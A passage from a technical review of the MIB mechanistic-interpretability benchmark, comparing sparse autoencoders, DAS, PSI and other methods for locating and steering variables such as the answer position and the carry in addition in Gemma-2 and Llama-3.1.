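A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the method may have missed a variable that the model represents. MIB's best-known negative results are the weak scores for SAE features and for the carry in addition problems. Mueller and colleagues also rank the methods they tested, and other researchers can rely on that ranking only if it holds for tasks and models outside the benchmark.

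### Sparse autoencoders on MIB

The comparisons between SAE features and ordinary coordinates cover only public dictionaries, features selected by DBM, and variables named in advance. SAE features trail in all 16 of these comparisons. In the four that use ARC science questions, they average 9 to 14 points below ordinary coordinates.

In Mueller and colleagues' table, masks over SAE features have a higher mean than principal components in 10 of the 16 combinations, including all six for cities, and tie in one. This contradicts their claim that SAE masks are the worst method "across the board" apart from whole-state patching. Four of the five combinations where SAE features do worse are on ARC. Principal components probably do better there because ARC has 2,251 training questions, compared with about 100 for the colour task. Mueller and colleagues suspected that the small colour dataset had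 harmed the principal components, and the ARC results support this.

Reconstruction error may partly explain why SAEs score lower. An SAE intervention keeps the base input's error, so it cannot copy any part of the variable that the dictionary fails to represent. As a rough check, consider the answer letter on ARC. Each model has a layer where copying the whole vector scores 100 percent, so selecting too many features cannot lower a mask's score there. Masks over ordinary coordinates reach 99 percent in Gemma-2 and 100 in Llama-3.1, but masks over SAE features reach 89 and 94. Either the dictionaries miss some of the information about the letter, or training ended before the masks had selected enough features.

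### Choosing features for steering

Mueller and colleagues see the same pattern in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, which means changing a model's internal state so that its answers include a chosen concept. For example, if a user asks where to go today, the steered answer should mention the Golden Gate Bridge. A second language model judges whether the answer is fluent, relevant and about the concept. To steer with an SAE, *AxBench* selected the feature that best predicted whether a text contained the concept and increased its value.

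In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who also co-wrote MIB, blame the poor SAE results partly on this choice of feature. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in the prompt, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. One of their input features responded to "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". To find output features, they amplify each feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with its weights become more likely. Few features have both high input scores and high output scores.

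The table below gives steering scores, where higher is better, for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model at two layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
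| SAE, new run with output features only | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which fits a comparison with the SAE scores published in AxBench. Their filtered run scored 1.9 times as high as their own unfiltered run at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. At layer 31, most of the gain over AxBench therefore came from other differences between the two experiments.

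Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also brought SAEs close to LoRA on this benchmark, using supervision to select and label the features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the features most correlated with a behaviour works poorly, and recommends adding similar features because an SAE can split one concept across several features.

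These replies weaken the case against SAEs on AxBench, but they matter less for MIB because DBM already selects features by their effect on the model's output and can select as many as needed. SAE features still trailed with this more suitable selection method.

### Newer dictionaries on RAVEL

The GemmaScope dictionaries use the JumpReLU design, which sets a feature to zero unless its value passes a learned threshold. JumpReLU is still among the leading designs, so MIB's results for Gemma-2 are not due to an obsolete SAE. The published MIB baselines include no newer dictionaries, but several groups have scored some newer ones on RAVEL through SAEBench. SAEBench compares SAEs only with one another, so it cannot show whether they beat ordinary coordinates.

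*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that more training data did not raise this score. In one series, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.657 and one trained on 500 million scored 0.641. *C²R* (2026) adds a training constraint that reduces concept splitting, but its RAVEL scores are about the same as the unmodified SAE's.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a good score requires learned features. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2's layer 12 and compared them with versions that had one part fixed at random values. In one version, the directions that the features add to the hidden vector stayed random throughout training. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on RAVEL and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

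One explanation is that the scores depend mostly on the step that chooses the features. The hidden vector has only 2,304 dimensions, so 73,728 random directions offer many combinations to choose from. If so, RAVEL scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses. This would weaken any claim that a newer SAE is better because it scores well, but it would not strengthen the case for SAEs over ordinary coordinates.

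*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated the same GemmaScope SAE five times with different seeds. The combined RAVEL score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so noise is not its main problem. The success rate for changing the target attribute varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.019. The combined score averages this rate with the rate for preserving other attributes, so the two rates must have moved in opposite directions by almost the same amount.

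Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. A different variant had the highest success rate for changing the attribute with each seed. The combined score separated the variants, but only slightly. Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features, because that requires a synthetic model and RAVEL needs a real one.

### Variables that nobody named in advance

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend SAEs by arguing that they are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, while the negative results concern concepts that the researcher specified beforehand. One of those results covers 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the hidden vector directly. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, since an SAE's reconstruction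 of the vector cannot contain more information than the vector itself.

Their positive examples start without a specified concept. In one, researchers trained an SAE on news headlines, selected the features that predicted readers' engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE. Researchers can test each hypothesis on the headlines themselves, so an unreliable feature does less damage than it would in steering.

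MIB specifies all its variables in advance and has no task in which a method must propose one, so its results neither support nor contradict this defence. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge the opposing view that acting on known concepts is the more important problem, and that SAE research therefore deserves less attention.

### Possible causes of the low carry scores

DAS averages 31 percent on the carry variable in Gemma-2 and 54 percent in Llama-3.1, against a floor of about 25 percent. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly. DAS can find a carry variable that is easy to isolate, as it did in Chang and colleagues' small binary-adding network. But a language model is much larger, and the search could have failed for several other reasons.

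The baselines may have been applied at the wrong token positions. They were tested at two positions in every layer, the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt. The model has processed both ones digits by the first position, so it could compute the carry there, but it could also compute it at a token between the two or spread it over several tokens. By the end of the prompt, the model may have already added the carry to the tens digits and kept only the result.

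Weak training could explain some of the result in Gemma-2, where PSI, which has a larger training budget, scores 11 points higher than DAS at the best layer. In Llama-3.1, however, PSI reaches 64 and DAS 65, so the extra training does not seem to have helped there.

Mueller and colleagues think the difference between the models is likely due to Gemma-2 splitting numbers into single-digit tokens. An intervention in Gemma-2 can produce the right first digit and still fail on a later one. This may be why PSI's score at layer 19 rose from 46 to 71 percent when Muratore and Mathis compared only the two possible sums. Gemma-2 is also worse at addition, getting 65 percent of sums right on MIB's public test set compared with 96 percent for Llama-3.1.

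There is little evidence on non-linear representations. Mueller and colleagues mention "onion" representations, in which a network stores several items along the same directions at different magnitudes, so no linear subspace isolates a single item. The non-linear competition entry has no published score for the carry, and even a high score would have been ambiguous.

### How language models add

Independent studies suggest that a language model can add without a separate carry. Peng and colleagues summarise 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how a model computes 36+59. One feature represented a ones digit of 5, another represented problems of roughly 40 plus 50, and together they produced 95. This requires no carry, because only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5. The method is closely related to SAEs, so this is also an example of discovering variables that the researchers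 had not specified.

Nikankin and colleagues, who also worked on MIB, reached a compatible conclusion. They argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range. By contrast, networks trained specifically on addition compute the carry explicitly in a 2024 study by Quirke and Barez, which Muratore and Mathis cite.

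Suppose a model adds by combining a rough sum with an exact last digit, and an intervention copies the rough sum from the counterfactual input, 30+47, into the base input, 17+25. The result should be close to 77 and end in 2, so the model would answer 72 or 82. The causal model predicts 32, so the intervention fails.

The outcome is different for Mueller and colleagues' example of a pair designed to change the carry. The base input is 17+75 and the counterfactual is 11+71. Setting the carry to 0 changes the prediction from 92 to 82, which is also the correct answer to 11+71. An intervention that copied the rough sum or the entire answer would pass.

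If the other designed pairs work the same way, copying the entire answer would score close to 100 percent on them and close to 0 on the random pairs, for an average of about 50. Whole-state patching reaches 45 percent at its best layer in Llama-3.1, which fits this estimate. DAS reaches 65 percent, so it probably does more than copy the answer, but it is only about 15 points above the estimate, compared with 40 points above the floor of 25.

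The rough sum could also explain PSI's score of 71 percent in Gemma-2. Copying the rough sum would again succeed on the designed pairs. On random pairs, the size of the counterfactual sum is almost unrelated to its carry, so the intervention would favour the predicted sum about half the time. The average over both kinds of pairs would be about 75 percent, even without a carry variable.

The most plausible explanation for Llama-3.1's low score is that the model has no separate carry that works as MIB's causal model requires. The studies of how models add are better evidence for this than the benchmark score. Gemma-2 produces its answers digit by digit, which makes it more plausible than for Llama-3.1 that the low score reflects a failure of the test. Researchers could learn more by scoring designed and random pairs separately, and by testing the rough sum as a separate variable.

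### Where the ranking of methods changes

DAS has the highest mean score of MIB's five baselines in 17 of 18 combinations of task, model and variable. This count includes ARC but excludes indirect object identification because it uses a different scale.

The order of DAS and PSI is much less stable. The table below counts the combinations in which PSI scores higher than DAS, ties with it, or scores lower.

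| Task | Mean over layers: higher / tied / lower | Best layer: higher / tied / lower |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (colours) | 3 / 0 / 3 | 2 / 3 / 1 |
| ARC Easy | 3 / 0 / 1 | 4 / 0 / 0 |
| Addition | 1 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Cities | 0 / 0 / 6 | 0 / 0 / 6 |
| All | 7 / 0 / 11 | 7 / 3 / 8 |

At the best layer, PSI and DAS have exactly the same average score over the 18 combinations. PSI scores a total of 28 points lower than DAS on cities and 28 points higher across the other three tasks. The equal averages are therefore misleading, because the choice between the methods depends heavily on the task.

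The choice of summary measure can also change how methods rank. For the answer position on ARC in Gemma-2, DAS has a higher mean than PSI, 76 to 71, but PSI is one point ahead at the best layer.

The 18 combinations are not independent. The six losses on cities probably share a cause, because PSI trains towards the model's own probabilities for a list of countries, continents and languages. Those probabilities are often spread over many entries. For the continent, the most probable entry is correct on only 43.8 percent of prompts. Counting the six losses separately would exaggerate the evidence against PSI, as counting the four wins on ARC separately would exaggerate the evidence for it. Four tasks are too few to show which method would do better on a fifth.

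The competition entries and PSI are strong on different tasks. For a city's country in Llama-3.1, the entries score 12 points above DAS on average, while PSI scores four points below it. For the answer letter on the colour questions, PSI averages three points more than the non-linear entry. A researcher studying facts about cities would therefore choose a different method from one studying multiple-choice answers.

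### Correct answers and the model's own answers

A ranking also depends on the benchmark's definition of success. MIB filters out questions the language model gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis ran tests on those questions, using ARC and the last token of layer 17 in Gemma-2.

They trained 16-dimensional subspaces on 2,241 questions, of which the model answers 79.7 percent correctly. The subspaces differed only in the training target. The first target was the model's full set of probabilities for the four options, the second was the correct answer from the key, and the third was the model's top answer, treated as certain. The fourth kept the model's probability for its top answer and divided the rest evenly among the other three options.

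They then copied each subspace between 589 pairs of new questions. In 111 of these pairs, the model answers the counterfactual question wrongly. The table shows how often the model gave its own answer to the counterfactual question after the intervention, followed by the score on MIB's usual pairs. All figures are percentages averaged over three seeds.

| Training target | Own answer, all pairs | Own answer, 111 wrong answers | MIB score |
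|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities (PSI) | 94.8 | 85.9 | 70.03 |
| Top answer with its probability | 95.2 | 84.7 | 69.95 |
| Top answer only | 92.9 | 79.3 | 68.27 |
| Correct answer | 92.4 | 72.1 | 71.45 |

Training on correct answers gives the highest MIB score and the lowest agreement with the model's mistakes. The 1.4-point lead on MIB is weak evidence because both scores have standard deviations of more than a point across seeds. When Muratore and Mathis kept the colour questions that the model gets wrong, training on the model's probabilities gave the higher MIB score, 89.3 to 87.6. The 13.8-point gap in agreement with the model's mistakes is more convincing, although it amounts to only about 15 of the 111 pairs.

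Most of the improvement over correct-answer labels comes from using the model's own answer and its confidence. On questions it answers correctly, the model gives its top option an average probability of 0.78, so a target of 1 trains the subspace to produce more confidence than the model has. The probabilities of the other options add little to the agreement.

The subspace trained on correct answers is the worse choice for a researcher who wants to understand why a model makes mistakes, even though MIB ranks it first. MIB's scores cannot reflect this because the benchmark filters out the questions where the model's answer differs from the correct one.

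### Locating a variable and controlling it

Steering results do not measure how well a method locates a variable. On AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt steers best, even though prompting does not locate anything inside the model. Muratore and Mathis also cite a 2026 study by Galeone and colleagues, who found that the directions for detecting a concept are nearly perpendicular to those for steering with it.

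Muratore and Mathis compared the two abilities within the same subspaces. They added a controller, a small trained function that moves the hidden vector within a subspace to produce a requested answer. For example, a researcher can request the answer that would be right if the correct option were listed third, without supplying a counterfactual prompt.

For the answer position in Gemma-2, this controller produced 81.7 percent of the requested answers with a DAS subspace, 83.9 percent with a subspace of principal components, and 34.2 percent with a random subspace. On MIB, DAS scores 12 points higher than masks over principal components at the best layer for the same variable, so its advantage in locating the position did not carry over to controlling it.

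Training PSI and the controller together raised the success rate to 94.8 percent. Compared with training for location alone, it raised control by 7.9 points and lowered accuracy in the interchange test by 1.9. Longer training does not explain the gain, because subspaces trained only for location stopped improving at a level well below that of the jointly trained subspace.

The carry was harder to control. Joint training produced the requested answer in 63.7 percent of cases, while copying from the training prompt closest to the request did so in 50.8 percent, about the rate expected by chance. Under an easier rule that compares only the two possible sums, the controller succeeded in 93.2 percent of cases, so here too the model often generated neither sum.

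How well a subspace controls the model's answer can also depend on the format of the prompt. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces for the answer position on questions with lettered options, then replaced the letters with the digits 1 to 4. Copying the position from a digit-labelled question into a lettered one worked in 92 to 96 percent of pairs. The reverse worked in only 45 to 49 percent, although the model answers 95 percent of digit-labelled questions correctly. The subspace holds the position in both formats, but with digits the model's answer does not depend on that subspace alone. DAS and PSI gave similar results, so switching between them would not solve the problem.
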